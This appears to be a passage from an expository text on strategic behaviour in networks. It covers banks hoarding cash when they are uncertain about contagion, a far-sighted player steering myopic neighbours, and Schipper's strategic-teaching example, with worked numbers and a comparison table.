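They cite evidence from early in that crisis. Between June and December 2007, the average price of insurance against a large bank's default rose, but the prices for different banks moved closer together. The Bank for International Settlements suggested at the time that this might reflect a lack of transparency about banks' exposures. We would expect prices to converge if investors couldn't tell the exposed banks from the safe ones, but a threat that affected all banks alike could have had the same effect.

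A shared rescue can leave every bank better off. If the asset price stays at 1 and each of the 20 banks pays 0.11 towards the troubled bank's bill, no bank fails or needs to sell. The worst result that a distant bank must prepare for improves from 0.8 to about 1.07. No bank would pay voluntarily, because its own 0.11 is too little to stop the losses. Distant banks should still want the shared rescue here, even though most of them could have ignored the event if they had known their position in the network.

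Denser networks spread each loss across more banks, but they don't necessarily prevent such panics, because each bank has more borrowers to check, and those borrowers have more borrowers of their own. In one comparison by Caballero and Simsek, these two effects cancel out exactly. A manufacturer could face the same uncertainty if it hears of a fire at a distant factory but doesn't know where its suppliers buy their parts. It might build up stocks it turns out not to need, although unlike the banks, it may be able to get an honest answer from its suppliers by asking them.

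### Steering short-sighted neighbours

Far-sighted players can also benefit from knowing that others are myopic. *Learning from Personal Experience* (Ellison, 1997) considers one rational player among myopic ones. Theorists often defend myopia by arguing that no single person in a large population can change what others will do later. This defence is good if everyone mixes with everyone, but much weaker on a network.

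In the earlier example of two messaging apps, neighbours earn 2 each for matching on A and 3 each for matching on B. Suppose everyone on a ring starts with A and updates myopically, except one far-sighted player, who switches to B and stays there. She earns 0 instead of 4 in the first round. As on the long line, a player switches to B if one neighbour uses it, so both her neighbours switch and she earns 6 from the second round on. She gives up 4 once to gain 2 in every later round, which is worthwhile if her w is above 2/3. If she had been myopic too, everyone would have stayed with A.

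The size of the ring makes no difference to her, because even with a million players on it, she would still be half of what each of her neighbours sees. The others eventually switch too, but she doesn't need to know that they exist.

If everyone interacts with everyone, the size of the group matters a great deal. Players switch to B when at least 40% of the people they deal with use it. In a group of three, the far-sighted player makes up half of each other player's contacts, so the others switch. In a group of four she makes up only a third, so they don't switch, and she would lose money forever by staying with B. Her best choice is then the myopic one. She would also fail to make her neighbours switch on a square grid, whether it has 100 players or a million, because she makes up only a quarter of each neighbour's contacts. The defence of myopia therefore depends on how large a share of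 other players' contacts one player makes up, and in a sparse network this share can stay large however many players there are.

Steering also has to work quickly. Suppose she could win over her neighbours, but only after earning nothing for T rounds. The attempt is worthwhile if w^T is at least 2/3, which allows at most 40 rounds even when w is 0.99.

In the effort game, the benefit of steering depends on the strength of interaction. On the five-player line with λ = 0.25, committing to a higher effort eventually raises player 1's payoff by only about 0.5%. With λ = 0.45, the eventual gain is 17%, from 5.05 to 5.93, but player 1 has to increase its effort from 3.18 to 5.17, and its payoff drops to 3.07 until the others start to respond.

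Steering doesn't always lead to an equilibrium of the original game. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2021) gives an example with two players, Rowena and Colin. Rowena's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Colin chooses left | Colin chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena chooses top | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena chooses bottom | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Whichever choice Colin makes, Rowena earns more from top than from bottom. Colin's best response to top is right, so in the only equilibrium she earns 13. But suppose Colin doesn't know her payoffs and learns to respond to what she does. If she always chooses bottom, he will learn to choose left, and she will earn 15. She loses 4 per round while he is still choosing right. Once he has switched to left, she must keep choosing bottom even though top would earn her 16, because he would soon learn to respond to top.

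Schipper proves that this is a general problem for theories of learning. The result covers any learning rule that ignores other players' payoffs and leads to equilibrium in every finite game that has one without randomisation. If everyone else follows such a rule, somebody can gain by abandoning it and teaching the others instead. Experimenters have seen people teach in this way, which helped players reach equilibrium in some experiments, but in others people used it for their own advantage and moved the game further from equilibrium.

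The theorem concerns two players who each see everything the other does. If Colin had 20 neighbours and responded to their average choice, Rowena's influence on him would be much smaller, and she would also have to consider who else was trying to teach him.

### How much knowledge and foresight each case needs

Players need very different things to cheat, hoard or steer. The foresight figures in this table are for players who value all rounds equally.

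| | What the player must know | How far ahead it must look | How the distant event reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding not to cheat on the one-way ring | That others pass defection on, and roughly how long the ring could be | At least 6 rounds with 5 firms, 149 with 100 | Through its neighbour's action, after going all the way round |
| Hoarding cash | Its own debtor, which bank is in trouble and how large the loss is | Until debts fall due | As news, before any loss arrives |
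| Steering neighbours on the ring | How its neighbours respond to what they see | At least 3 rounds | It starts the change itself |

Only the banks react to something far away that they did not cause and that has not yet affected their neighbours. They need news from beyond their neighbourhood to do this, so a bank that saw only its own debtor's behaviour would not panic. The firms and the far-sighted app user need only local observation, but they cannot be myopic.

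A regulator who published a map of the network would therefore get opposite results in the first two cases. Seventeen of the 20 banks would see that they were safe and stop selling. The firms that thought their ring might have only five members would learn that it had 20 and start to cheat.
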